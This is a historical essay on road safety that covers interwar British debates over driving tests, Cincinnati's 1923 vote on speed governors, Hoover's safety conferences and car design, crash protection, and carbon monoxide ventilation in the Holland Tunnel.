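Lord Denman, speaking for the motoring organisations, said beginners caused few accidents. He blamed skilled drivers who got into tight places and relied on their skill to get out. Russell agreed, and doubted that an examination of skill would do any good. The Marquess of Londonderry, for the government, objected to the cost and the number of officials testing would need, when the country issued about two million licences a year.

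Cecil and Londonderry also disagreed about whether British roads were unusually dangerous. Cecil said Britain had 2.44 deaths a year for every thousand motor vehicles and the United States about one. Londonderry replied that in 1923 the United States had 18.4 deaths for every 100,000 people and Britain about 7.5. Both comparisons could be right, since Americans had far more cars per person.

A select committee agreed that the authorities should be satisfied of a driver's competence, but thought an examination might not be necessary and recommended dropping the Bill. Cecil told the Lords in April 1929 that witnesses from motoring organisations had called tests of skill useless and even dangerous (Hansard (1929)). The Bill never became law. The Royal Commission also rejected tests, and proposed instead that drivers declare that they were physically fit.

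Some of Cecil's other ideas were later adopted. Parliament made insurance compulsory in 1930. The committee intensely disliked his proposal to reshape the road surface, and British councils did not begin to build speed humps widely until the 1980s.

### Compulsory at last

In 1933 the Commons rejected another proposal for a driving test, by 268 votes to 38. The minister wanted to wait for a year's accident records, which would show whether many accidents came from mistakes that a test could correct (Commercial Motor's *Road and Rail Traffic Bill*). The Lords considered a test for lorry drivers that year, and Commercial Motor reported Londonderry's worry that if Parliament accepted it, the same rule would logically have to apply to everyone.

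Within a year the government had changed its mind. When the Earl of Plymouth introduced the new Bill, he reminded the Lords that more than 7,000 people had died on the roads in 1933 (Hansard (1934)). The Minister of Transport, Oliver Stanley, thought the rules for learners would matter most, because beginners would have to display L plates and drive with a qualified companion. Motoring organisations fought the plan, according to *introduction l test*, a history of the test. Stanley's successor, Leslie Hore-Belisha, appointed 250 examiners, and the test became compulsory on 1 June 1935, nearly 33 years after Lucas had asked for one. The government avoided much of the expense by exempting anyone who had held a licence before April 1934.

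Some American states had begun testing drivers earlier. Rhode Island started in 1908, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Missouri issued licences from 1903 but did not examine drivers until 1952, and South Dakota did not examine them until 1959. Comparing these states' death rates would reveal little about the test's effect, because Rhode Island is small and urban, with slower traffic and nearer hospitals. The New Republic named Oregon, Minnesota and New York as three states where deaths fell in 1925. New York had just extended licensing to all its drivers, but Minnesota did not license ordinary drivers until the 1930s.

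### Did the test save lives?

The same history credits the British test with a major part in the long fall in road deaths since 1930, but its summary gives no supporting figures. The 11% fall in deaths in 1935 is poor evidence of the test's effect, because the speed limit in towns began the same year. Most drivers had never taken the test, and only about 7% of candidates failed in March 1935, so it kept very few bad drivers off the road. It may have done more good by making beginners practise. By late 1939 the failure rate had risen to 37%, but then the war and the blackout made comparing deaths almost meaningless.

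Later research has found small effects or none. In 2002 Britain added a hazard perception test, in which candidates watch films and respond to developing dangers. A study for the government linked the test to about 11% fewer accidents for which new drivers accepted some blame, excluding accidents at low speed. In DeKalb County, Georgia, researchers randomly assigned about 16,000 teenagers to different driving courses or to none, and found no lasting reduction in crashes. That experiment tested teaching rather than examinations, but it casts doubt on the idea that better skills make drivers much safer. After Norway made skid training compulsory for new drivers in 1979, young men had more accidents on slippery roads, probably because they had become overconfident. These findings are consistent with the views of Denman and Russell.

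They were wrong about beginners, though. New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and even the American table of 1926 listed inexperience as the fourth most common cause of accidents. Rosslyn, Rosebery and Cecil were right about this danger, though none of them estimated its size. It is still unclear how much their remedy reduced it. Balfour of Burleigh's practical objection proved the most mistaken, since Britain now tests well over a million people a year.

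## The Cincinnati vote on speed governors, 1923

In November 1923, the people of Cincinnati, Ohio, voted on whether to require a speed governor on every car in the city. The device would have stopped cars from going faster than 25 mph. Unlike a driving test, which tries to make drivers safer, the measure would have changed the car itself.

Motor vehicles killed about 13,000 Americans in 1921, twice as many as in 1915, according to History News Network's *When Cities Put Up Monuments to Traffic Deaths*. Most of the victims were pedestrians, and almost half were children. In June 1922 Baltimore's mayor unveiled a 25-foot obelisk to 130 local children who had died in accidents the year before. Newspapers had little sympathy for drivers. In 1923 the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, quoted in a University of Virginia article, called the plea of unavoidable accident "the perjury of a murderer", even when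 a child had darted into traffic.

Cincinnati had about 400,000 people, and cars were killing more than 100 of them a year. In 1917 the city had limited cars to 8 mph in the business district and 15 mph in residential areas, but motorists mostly ignored the limits. It had also confined pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks. Cincinnati Magazine describes the arrest that August of a Mrs Mongan, who hit a policeman when he grabbed her arm as she crossed a junction diagonally.

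### The campaign

In June 1922 a committee led by a lawyer, Eli Frankenstein, announced a petition for compulsory governors, which would shut off a car's engine at 25 mph. About 42,000 people signed it, more than a tenth of the city's population, according to the historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007). *Traffic Fatalities* (Dawid, 2012) attributes the campaign to anger over children's deaths. The committee's members never explained their reasons, but their advertisements told voters that the measure could save their children's lives.

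All of the committee's money, $1,392.66, came from Walter Pentlarge, who made barrel bungs. In 1915 he had hit a four-year-old boy with his car. The boy was only slightly hurt and was blamed for the accident.

Opponents of the ordinance raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, some of them large companies. Norton describes a massive campaign by frightened motor interests, but the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council opposed the measure too. Estate agents predicted that property values would fall. In full-page advertisements, opponents warned that the ordinance would build a wall around the city, because visitors would also need governors. Alfred Allen, a former congressman, expected the courts to find the ordinance unreasonable. Opponents also made the good technical objection that a driver could shift into neutral at the top of a hill and coast down as fast as the wheels would turn.

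The measure lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. It received only a third as many votes as the petition had signatures. Some people may have signed just to get the question on the ballot, and others may have changed their minds or been unable to vote. Self-interest probably mattered too. The United States had about 15 million motor vehicles for 112 million people, so many voters had a car or hoped to buy one.

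Speed governors still had support after the vote. When the magazine American City surveyed police chiefs in 1926, 318 wanted their cities to require governors and 161 did not. On average they suggested a maximum of about 35 mph.

### From speeding to jaywalking

Norton argues that the Cincinnati vote, more than any other event, taught "motordom" (carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs) that it had to change what people thought streets were for. If people blamed speed for pedestrian deaths, the obvious remedy was to slow cars down, which would take away much of what the industry was selling. Blaming careless walking instead shifted the remedy to keeping people out of the road.

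At the time, custom favoured pedestrians. People crossed wherever they liked, and children played in the street. Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that in 1914 the Chamber of Commerce of Rome, New York, asked people not to "manicure your nails on the street car tracks". Juries usually made the car owner pay, regardless of who had caused the accident.

Within months of the vote, George Graham of the carmakers' National Automobile Chamber of Commerce was promoting a news service on accidents. Reporters would fill in the association's forms, and the association would analyse them and send its findings back to the newspapers. Before the first forms came back, Graham was saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. In November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, complained that it had become fashionable to blame 70 to 90% of accidents on jaywalking.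 He suspected that the industry was hiding its own faults.

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Norton found 119 articles in five large newspapers that used the word up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone. Safety campaigns had spread the word by embarrassing people. Boy Scouts handed cards to pedestrians who crossed in the wrong place, and in a New York parade a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

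Los Angeles turned this into a system. The city's Traffic Commission, which motor interests dominated, hired a Harvard graduate student, Miller McClintock, to write a traffic ordinance that took effect in January 1925. Downtown, pedestrians had to use crosswalks and obey signals. Where there were no signals, they could raise a hand to stop traffic. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let the crowd laugh at them. The local automobile club arranged radio talks on the new rules and won support for tunnels that would take children under the road to school.

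Hoover's national safety conference based its model ordinance of 1927–28 on the Los Angeles rules, but left out pedestrians' right to stop cars with a raised hand. According to Hill (2025), in *Walk*, an interview with Norton, 23 cities outside California had adopted all or part of the model by late 1930, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had made versions of it state law. Enforcement varied, and many cities fined pedestrians for a week or two and then stopped.

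### Objections to Norton's account

The vote could have sped up the campaign against jaywalking, but it did not start it, which complicates Norton's account. Kansas City was enforcing a law against jaywalking in 1912, and Cincinnati had its own rules for pedestrians six years before the vote. In 1920, Charles Hayes of the Chicago Motor Club was already arguing that streets "are made for vehicles to run upon". Conflict over streets was also older than cars, since electric streetcars had endangered pedestrians.

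Some historians give ordinary Americans a larger role in the change. Scott Bottles concluded that the public in Los Angeles chose cars over mass transit, and John Rae wrote of a national "love affair" with the motor vehicle. The Cincinnati result fits their view fairly well, because advertising alone is unlikely to explain a majority of more than six to one. Norton told Hill that Americans welcomed cars but never chose to depend on them. Clay McShane puts more weight on city planners, who wanted to rebuild cities around the car and shared interests with the motor trade.

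Historians also disagree about how much Americans of the 1920s minded the deaths. Norton's later article *Four Paradigms* (2015) rejects the claim that Americans of that time were unusually tolerant of them. It argues that historians who say so are judging the period by later safety methods.

It is also hard to show that the publicity worked. Norton concedes in a footnote that he cannot prove that car advertising shaped newspapers' editorial policy, and that coverage in Los Angeles may just have reflected readers' views. The carmakers' own table of accidents in 1926 put fast driving first and drink last, so they did not always blame pedestrians in their figures. People also had a strong reason to leave the road whatever they read in the newspapers, because a car might hit them. Norton has good evidence that the industry set out to shift the blame, but much less evidence that the blame would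 not have shifted without the industry's efforts.

### Could a governor have worked?

British MPs had proposed something similar fifteen years earlier. On 20 July 1908, Cathcart Wason asked the government to warn manufacturers that after a certain date it would not register any car that could exceed 20 mph in ordinary conditions (Hansard, 1908). Harold Cox wanted to ban any car that could do more than 15 mph on the level, because fast cars raised dust and broke up roads.

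John Burns, the minister responsible, replied that the Royal Commission on Motor Cars had studied compulsory mechanical limits in detail and rejected them. He preferred to lower the legal limit in particular places, and had granted most of the 69 requests to do so. When another member told him that an automatic governor already existed, Burns said that as an engineer he knew "how governors can be tampered with".

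Engineers had used governors on steam engines since the eighteenth century. In the usual design, the engine spins a pair of weights, which swing outward as the engine speeds up and gradually close the throttle. The American army's Liberty lorry of the First World War had a governor that limited it to about 15 mph. A carmaker could therefore have built a governor in 1923, but it would have had several weaknesses.

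A governor driven by the engine limits engine speed, so the car's top speed depends on the gear. A governor set for 25 mph in top gear would hold the car to a much lower speed in low gear, which drivers needed for steep hills. A governor driven by the wheels would avoid this problem, but every model already on the road would have needed its own fitting. Neither type could apply the brakes, which mattered in a city as hilly as Cincinnati. Ignoring friction, a car that rolled over the top of a hill at 25 mph would reach 40 mph after dropping 33 feet.

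Enforcing the rule would have been harder than building the governors. The police could have sealed and inspected them, and a car doing 40 mph on a level street would have been evidence of tampering. But the city would also have had to deal with every visiting car, and its own residents would have been limited to 25 mph even in open country. Governors suited taxis and lorries better, because companies that wanted to limit their drivers' speed could check the devices themselves.

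A limit of 25 mph would still have mattered to pedestrians. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research body set up by the American Automobile Association, estimated how the risk to a pedestrian rises with the speed at which a vehicle hits them:

| Average risk | Severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 mph | 23 mph |
| 25% | 23 mph | 32 mph |
| 50% | 31 mph | 42 mph |
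| 75% | 39 mph | 50 mph |
| 90% | 46 mph | 58 mph |

The table's figures are averages for American crashes in the 1990s, adjusted to a later mix of pedestrians and vehicles. The risk at a given speed is much higher for older people, and it also depends on the vehicle. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 2024 that a pedestrian hit at 27 mph has a 30% chance of serious injury if the vehicle is a typical car and 62% if it is a typical pickup truck. The risk of death at a given speed was probably higher in 1923, when hospitals had no antibiotics.

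Speed also affects whether a car hits anyone. Suppose a child steps out 110 feet ahead, the driver takes a second and a half to react, and the brakes slow the car at 0.4 g, which is plausible for the two-wheel brakes of the time. A car doing 25 mph stops after about 107 feet, but one doing 40 mph is still going nearly 37 mph when it reaches the child. At that speed, by Tefft's figures, the risk of death is more than a third.

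Nobody knows how many lives the ordinance would have saved, because nobody recorded how fast cars were going when they killed people in Cincinnati. A car with a governor could still have gone three times the downtown speed limit, and it could still have killed a child who stepped out too close for it to stop in time.

### Speed limiters now

Modern limiters can adjust to the local limit, which solves one of the main problems of 1923. Since July 2024 every new car sold in the European Union has had intelligent speed assistance, which finds the limit from a map, a camera that reads road signs, or both. The carmaker chooses whether the system warns the driver or reduces the engine's power. The driver can override the system or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. A stricter version may follow. *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* (Hughes,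 2026) cites a Daily Mail report that cars could be enforcing limits by satellite positioning as early as 2030.

American states have instead started with the worst offenders. In July 2026 Virginia became the first to put a speed-limiter programme for them fully into effect. Judges there can order a driver to use a limiter, and the state had installed 90 by October (Harmon 2026, *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months*). The driver can exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice per journey, for example to merge with traffic. Washington State, New Mexico, Georgia, Illinois, Maryland and New York City are preparing similar programmes, and ten more states have considered bills this year (Hurd 2026, *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*). In Illinois, two offences within a year will be enough for a driver to be required to use a limiter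 (Miletich, *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*).

Some of the old objections still apply to Virginia's limiter. Hurd notes that it cannot brake, so it would not stop a car from coasting downhill too fast, and one driver has already got into trouble for tampering with it. A new fault is that it sometimes misidentifies the road a car is on, so it could hold a driver on a 65 mph highway to the 35 mph limit of the street alongside.

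Virginia's programme is far too small to show an effect on deaths. The United States has roughly one road death a year for every 6,500 licensed drivers. Even if the hundred or so drivers in the programme were 20 times as dangerous as average, they would cause only about one death every three years without limiters. A trial on New York City's own vehicles was more informative because it measured speeding. With limiters, the share of time that drivers spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64%.

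The best crash figures come from lorries. In 2012, Richard Hanowski and colleagues compared American lorries with and without speed limiters, looking at crashes of the kind a limiter might prevent. Lorries without limiters had 5 such crashes a year per 100 vehicles, and those with them had 1.4. Some of the difference may be because companies that use limiters are more careful. Most cars on Europe's roads are older than its rule, so there is no good estimate yet of the rule's effect on deaths. A system that only beeps will probably prevent fewer deaths than one that cuts the power.

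Supporters of the Cincinnati ordinance were *accurate* about the danger. The city's motor deaths rose from 103 in 1923 to 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934, though traffic was growing too. Their remedy was *premature*, because a single fixed limit suited neither hills nor country roads, and one city could hardly enforce it on cars from elsewhere. Wason's 1908 proposal was *premature* for similar reasons. Cox was right that speed raised dust, but tar solved that problem without lower speeds. The opponents' predictions of economic ruin can't be scored, since the ordinance never took effect. A rule for taxis and lorries alone would have avoided most practical objections, and Cincinnati could have tried one in 1923.

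## Hoover's safety conferences and the design of the car

Thirteen months after Cincinnati voted down speed governors, Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, opened a national conference on road safety in Washington. More than 900 people attended on 15 and 16 December 1924, according to Transportation History's *A First-of-a-Kind Highway Safety Conference Takes Place in Washington, D.C* (2021). They included police chiefs, railway managers, trade unionists and members of women's clubs.

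According to the published proceedings, National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924), nine national associations helped the Department of Commerce organise and pay for the conference. Two represented insurers, six represented carmakers, motorists, taxi owners, railways, streetcar companies and business in general, and the ninth was the National Safety Council. The list doesn't show that carmakers controlled the findings, because the associations had different interests. Insurers paid for injuries, for example, and railways wanted fewer cars on their crossings.

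Eight committees had been working for six months. The director of the census chaired the statistics committee. George Graham, the car company executive who had promoted the industry's accident news service, chaired the one on public relations. Henry Crane, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, chaired the committee on the motor vehicle. Its 15 members came from vehicle makers, haulage and taxi fleets, insurers, laboratories and federal bureaus, and none represented a hospital or a medical body.

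### Counting the dead

Hoover told the delegates that traffic had killed 22,600 people in 1923 and that about 85% of accidents were due to cars. The government's modern figure for that year is only 17,870, mainly because Hoover's total covered every kind of street and highway traffic. National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Statistics*, dated January 1926, breaks down the exact total of 22,621:

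| Charged to | Deaths in 1923 |
|---|---|
| Automobiles | 16,452 |
| Trains at level crossings | 2,268 |
| Streetcars | 2,006 |
| Other vehicles | 1,559 |
| Motorcycles | 336 |

The statisticians assigned each death to the heavier vehicle, so they counted a motorist killed by a train at a crossing as a train death. Cars were involved in nearly 80% of crossing deaths in 1924. Applying that share to 1923 and adding motorcycles gives about 18,600 deaths. A few hundred deaths in collisions between cars and streetcars would bring the total to about 19,200, which matches Hoover's 85%. The modern figure is 7% lower than 19,200, probably because the government's counting rules are narrower.

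Counts for 1924 differ in much the same way. The committee attributed 17,566 deaths to automobiles but thought motor vehicles were involved in about 20,000, while an insurers' bureau reported 19,000, according to Papers Past's *Toll of the Motor*.

The injury figures were much less reliable than the death figures. Hoover gave 678,000 serious injuries for 1923, which the committee had calculated by assuming 30 for each of the 22,600 deaths. For 1924 it assumed 25 per death and got 582,275, so serious injuries seemed to fall by nearly 100,000 in a year when deaths rose.

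### The careless driver

Hoover thought incompetence, carelessness and recklessness were the largest causes of accidents. He put less weight on missing safeguards, confusing traffic rules and roads built for other uses. He said most motorists were careful, and he blamed the minority who weren't for 35 to 50% of all accidents, but gave no source for the figure.

Later in the speech he said that the great majority of accidents were in themselves proof of incompetence, carelessness or recklessness. This claim is hard to reconcile with his figure of 35 to 50%. It is also circular, because it uses the accident as evidence that the driver was careless. Even at his upper figure, removing every bad driver from the road would have left half the accidents. But he was convinced that "a large corrective must be more vigorous punishment".

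Hoover was much less sure at the second conference in March 1926. According to National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926), he told delegates that "very little is known" about what causes a particular accident. The cause given in an accident report was often only a contributing factor, or not a cause at all. A committee under the psychologist Walter Bingham had studied the question but could not say how much was due to people and how much to vehicles or roads. Hoover still wanted drastic penalties for deliberate offenders, but he admitted that the country was trying to stop accidents without knowing what caused many of them. The conference called for a national research programme, and the third conference repeated the call four years later in nearly the same words.

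Rising deaths were also poor evidence that drivers were getting worse. The New Republic (1926) pointed out that deaths had risen 10% in 1925 while car registrations rose nearly 13%, and concluded that accidents per mile were probably falling.

Some evidence favoured controlling drivers. In 1930 Robert Lamont, by then Secretary of Commerce, compared the growth in deaths and vehicle registrations across regions from 1920 to 1928, according to the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Ways and Means to Traffic Safety* (1930). In the North Atlantic states, where licensing was stricter, deaths rose half as fast as registrations. In eight Southern states, deaths rose 286% and registrations 224%. Lamont credited the stricter laws for the difference, but the regions also differed in roads, towns and how long people had owned cars.

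Lamont reported that deaths among adults more than doubled over seven years, while deaths among children rose by less than 25%. He credited safety lessons and school patrols. Parents may also have kept their children out of the street, which would have saved lives but taken away a place to play.

Later research supported part of Hoover's theory. In the 1970s, investigators from Indiana University examined crashes in detail and found that human error was a probable cause of about 93% of them. The road or weather contributed to about a third and the vehicle to about an eighth (many crashes had several causes). But many of the errors were ordinary, such as failing to look properly, so Hoover was wrong to picture a small group of bad drivers endangering everyone else. His theory also left out what happens after a mistake. If a driver looks away for a second and crashes, whether anyone dies depends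 partly on the car.

### What the committees asked of the car

Crane's committee accepted that the vast majority of accidents had causes other than mechanical ones, but thought better design could still prevent some. These were its main requests, from National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on the Motor Vehicle* (1924):

| Part | Request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
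| Brakes | Stop within 50 feet from 20 mph on a dry, hard road | A stopgap until engineers agreed on a braking code |
| Steering | No more than about 15 degrees of play | Loose steering caused numerous accidents |
| Pedals | More space between brake and accelerator | In many cars it took care not to press both |
| Driver's view | Aim for a clear view of 180 degrees, and fit a windscreen cleaner | Pillars and curtains hid traffic coming from the side |
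| Lights | Enforce the existing rules and study glare further | Only a few states enforced them |
| Bumpers | Standardise the height and study their effect on safety | Nobody knew whether they saved lives |

The braking standard works out to only about 0.27 g, roughly a third of what a modern car can achieve. At that rate, a car travelling at 40 mph would need 200 feet to stop, plus the distance it covered before the driver reacted.

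The request about pedals is relevant to a story Hoover told the conference. He said a man with a wooden leg, who had never driven before, had mistaken the accelerator for the brake and run down Hoover's friend on the sidewalk. Hoover used the story to argue for testing drivers, which was reasonable, but a better pedal layout would have made the mistake less likely for any driver.

The committee also considered speed governors. It repeated the objection from Cincinnati that a governor on the engine could not limit a car's speed while it coasted downhill, but it thought a practical device that controlled the speed of the vehicle "would be desirable". The full conference adopted much of the committee's other advice word for word but left this out. Carmakers and delegates who liked to drive fast both had an interest in dropping it.

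Almost everything on the committee's list was meant to prevent crashes. The report's only remark on injuries inside the car was that bumpers might make passengers somewhat safer, and it had no facts to support this. The committee treated the windscreen as something to see through, warning that a thin layer of dust could block half the light, and did not discuss how the glass injured passengers' faces.

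The committee gave more thought to people outside the car. Manufacturers had designed bumpers to protect the vehicle, and the committee suspected that the bumpers' height endangered pedestrians. This was a sensible concern when about 60% of the people killed in traffic were on foot. It also came long before the European Union began, in 2005, to require tests of how new car models strike pedestrians.

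The conferences of 1926 and 1930 asked carmakers to keep improving lights, pedals, brakes, the driver's view and "other safety features". Lamont praised the manufacturers' "remarkable results in the development of a safe vehicle" and blamed owners for neglecting their cars. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety estimated in 1930 that defects, mostly in brakes and lights, contributed to at least 15% of fatal accidents.

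The official accident forms made it harder to notice anything else. In 1924 the conference recommended that investigators record 18 facts about each accident, and in 1926 it raised the number to 21. The facts included the weather, the driver's age, mental condition and relation to the car's owner, and the "extent and character" of injuries. Neither list included which part of the car had caused an injury, so a state could have completed every form without learning how many drivers had been killed by hitting the steering column.

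### Hoover's forecast

In 1924 Hoover said that if the work continued, he looked forward "with the greatest confidence to a steady reduction of the accident rate". The government's later figures show what happened:

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 18,400 | 17.55 |
| 1926 | 22,194 | 15.77 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
| 1932 | 27,979 | 13.95 |
| 1934 | 34,240 | 15.88 |
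| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 10.89 |

Yearly deaths more than doubled by 1937. Deaths per mile fell by 38% between 1924 and 1940, but the rate was slightly higher in 1934 than in 1926.

Hoover's forecast was wrong by his own use of the word "rate". He didn't define the word, and the forecast could be defended if he meant deaths per mile, shown in the last column. But earlier in the same speech he had used it for a figure that had risen 14% in a year, which cannot have been deaths per mile. In 1930, as President, he told the third conference that the accident rate "continues to rise" because safety measures could not keep up with the growth in traffic. He may still have been right that things would have been worse without the conferences.

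The statistics committee made a similar mistake in 1926. Automobile deaths had risen 20.3% in 1923 and only 6.8% in 1924, and the committee took the slowdown as a sign that safety work was "beginning to bear fruit". It hoped deaths would start to fall, but by Lamont's figures, motor deaths rose from 22,000 in 1925 to 31,000 in 1929.

Lamont preferred to measure deaths against the number of cars. There were 136 deaths for every 100,000 cars in 1920, 107 in 1926 and 117 in 1929, so driving seemed to be getting more dangerous again. His statisticians wondered whether people were driving faster, driving more recklessly or using each car more. The government's later estimates support the last explanation, because deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 15.8 to 15.0 between 1926 and 1929, while the distance driven per vehicle rose by roughly a sixth.

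### Crash protection

Crash protection means designing a vehicle to reduce injuries in a crash. When a car hits a wall, the people inside keep moving until something stops them. A person who stops from 30 mph over one foot undergoes an average deceleration of about 30 g, which a healthy adult can often survive if the force is spread over strong parts of the body. If a person's head hits a steel dashboard at the same speed and stops within an inch, it undergoes about 360 g. Seat belts, padded surfaces and collapsible steering columns give the body more distance in which to stop.

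Some of this technology existed before the conferences. In 1909 the French chemist Édouard Bénédictus patented laminated glass, which has a layer of plastic between two sheets of glass to hold the fragments together when it breaks. Ford made it standard in the windscreen of its Model A, launched in December 1927. In the 1930s Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired the faces of people injured in cars, urged carmakers to pad dashboards and remove projecting knobs. Chrysler adopted some of these ideas for its 1937 models.

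Hugh DeHaven gave the idea a scientific basis. As a trainee pilot in 1917 he survived a mid-air collision with severe internal injuries, which he blamed on the buckle of his safety belt. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. One woman had fallen 144 feet onto a metal ventilator, which crumpled beneath her by more than a foot. DeHaven concluded that the body could withstand far greater forces than people assumed if the forces were spread over enough distance and area, and that engineers could design vehicles to spread them.

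His group at Cornell University then collected evidence from aircraft and car crashes. Its investigators recorded details that the old accident forms had left out, such as which part of the car a person had hit and whether the doors had burst open. They found that people thrown from a car were several times as likely to die as those who stayed inside, which contradicted a common belief that it was safer to be "thrown clear".

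Careless driving remained a popular explanation for crashes, even among people who wanted better cars. Fales began *An American viewpoint on designing for safety* (1942) by saying that 15% of drivers were too incompetent, unfit or irresponsible to be allowed on the road.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked this way of thinking in *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. He argued that carmakers knew how to protect occupants in the "second collision", when they hit the inside of the car, and had chosen not to. The book's best-known chapter, on the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair, was less well supported, since a 1972 government study found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars.

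In September 1966 President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. The law's first administrator was William Haddon, the doctor who had studied alcohol in the blood of dead drivers. From 1968 new cars had to have seat belts, steering columns that absorbed the force of a crash, padded interiors and stronger door latches.

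In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of them and the new steering columns for about 80,000. Better brakes and other devices that prevent crashes accounted for some of the rest. The agency later estimated that more than 860,000 lives were saved between 1968 and 2019.

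These totals come from models that estimate how much each device reduces the risk of death, then calculate how many more people would have died without it. The economist Sam Peltzman objected in 1975 that drivers in safer cars would take more risks, shifting some of the deaths to pedestrians. Most later studies found this effect to be small, and it would have to be enormous to cancel a saving of this size. A better objection is that belts save only people who wear them. In the early 1980s fewer than one in six American drivers did, and it took state laws and police enforcement to raise the share to 86% by 2012. Educating and punishing drivers, as Hoover favored, therefore helped make crash protection work, which he could not have foreseen.

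Hoover was right that drivers' mistakes cause most crashes, but he expected punishment to do much to reduce deaths and overlooked the design of the car's interior. The engineers around him had less excuse for overlooking it, because laminated glass was already 15 years old and pilots had been wearing safety belts since at least 1917. Most victims in the 1920s were pedestrians, so crash protection for occupants could have helped only a minority, but that minority came to several thousand people a year.

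### Deaths a few at a time

President Coolidge sent the 1924 conference an address that was more insightful than most of its reports. He said Americans would shudder if all the year's traffic deaths "were concentrated into one calamity", and that the loss was no smaller for being "diffused in time and space". About 1,500 people died on the *Titanic* in 1912, and American traffic killed that many every 24 days in 1923. Governments agreed on new international lifeboat rules within two years of the sinking.

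But scattered deaths did shock people in the 1920s. Baltimore had built an obelisk to its dead children, and Hoover told the same conference that accidents had moved from the back pages to the front within two or three years. More than 200 newspapers were taking part in a daily study of accidents. Americans had not agreed on a remedy, and outrage about reckless drivers did not lead carmakers to change dashboards.

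Later figures fit Coolidge's remark better. In 1946 Time described the toll as mounting in its usual way, "four here, two there". It had reached 652,412 deaths in 20 years, more than in all the battles of American history. In 1954 President Eisenhower addressed more than 3,000 delegates at another safety conference. According to the Federal Highway Administration, he called its purpose essentially local but said anything that killed 38,000 Americans in a year was a national problem.

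Coolidge had also thought that Congress could not regulate local traffic and that safety was mainly a matter for the states. This made sense for speed limits and right of way, but much less for steering columns, since manufacturers sold the same cars in every state. A scandal helped get a federal safety law passed in 1966. General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee. The senators had begun their hearings before Nader's book came out, and deaths had been rising for several years, so the law might have passed anyway. But Congress had not passed such a law even with nearly 50,000 people dying each year, and after the apology both houses passed the safety bill unanimously.

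## Carbon monoxide and leaded petrol

Even a stationary car could kill people with its exhaust. When petrol burns with too little air, it produces carbon monoxide, a gas with no colour or smell. It binds to haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, more than 200 times as strongly as oxygen does, so even a little in the air can leave the body short of oxygen. Fieldner (1920), in *Automobile Exhaust Gases in Vehicular Tunnels*, mentions men found dead in closed garages. New York and New Jersey were then planning a tunnel about a mile and a half long to carry thousands of cars a day.

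### The Holland Tunnel

The tunnel under the Hudson would be the longest in the world for passenger vehicles. Its planners expected up to 1,900 vehicles an hour (Zang, *Gasoline Losses Due to Incomplete Combustion in Motor Vehicles*, 1921). Nobody knew whether a traffic jam in the middle would suffocate people (University of Illinois Alumni Association, *Ingenious*, 2018).

The chief engineer, Clifford Holland, needed to know how much poison cars gave off, how far fresh air had to dilute it, and how much power moving that air would take. Zang reports that carbon monoxide could make up from almost none to 12 or 13% of a car's exhaust, depending largely on the carburettor, and that nobody could safely estimate the average. The federal Bureau of Mines therefore tested 101 cars and lorries on the road. It took them straight from daily use without adjusting them, according to *Bureau Of Mines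 Experimental Tunnel For Studying The Removal Of Automotive Exhaust*.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had led medical research on poison gas during the war, and his colleague Howard Haggard studied how much the carbon monoxide had to be diluted. The team breathed air containing 100 to 1,000 parts per million of the gas, then repeated the tests on Yale medical students, according to *Preventing carbon monoxide poisoning in the Hudson River Tunnel in 1921* (2021). Henderson advised the tunnel commissions that people would feel no ill effects from 400 parts per million if they spent no more than 45 minutes in the tunnel. The Bureau of Mines confirmed this with its own tests, according to *Physiological Effects of Exposure to Low Concentrations of Carbon Monoxide* (Sayers, 1922). Henderson's volunteers had been resting at ordinary temperature and humidity, so the Bureau went on to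 study longer exposure, hard exercise, and heat and humidity.

Henderson and Haggard also worked out a rule of thumb for short exposures, which multiplies the parts of carbon monoxide per 10,000 by the hours of exposure. A result of 3 means no noticeable effect, 9 means headache and nausea, and 15 or more means danger to life. The tunnel limit comes to 3. To stay within it, the fans would have to dilute exhaust containing 12% carbon monoxide by a factor of 300.

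The Holland Tunnel opened in November 1927 with 84 fans in four buildings. Half blow fresh air in and half draw foul air out, and together they have 6,000 horsepower, according to Invention & Technology's *Holland Tunnel Ventilation System*. Fresh air enters beside the roadway from a duct underneath and exhaust leaves through the ceiling, so fumes travel only a few yards past the people inside instead of the length of the tunnel.

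Pittsburgh had no such ventilation system ready when it opened its Liberty tunnels in January 1924, and that May fumes overcame motorists in a traffic jam. Henderson's warning about tunnels was accurate, and engineers who acted on it prevented the harm. Other countries adopted his standards, according to West's *Yandell Henderson* (1998). One was Britain, where engineers used his research to plan the tunnel under the Mersey (Evening Post's *Motor Exhaust Dangers*, 1926).

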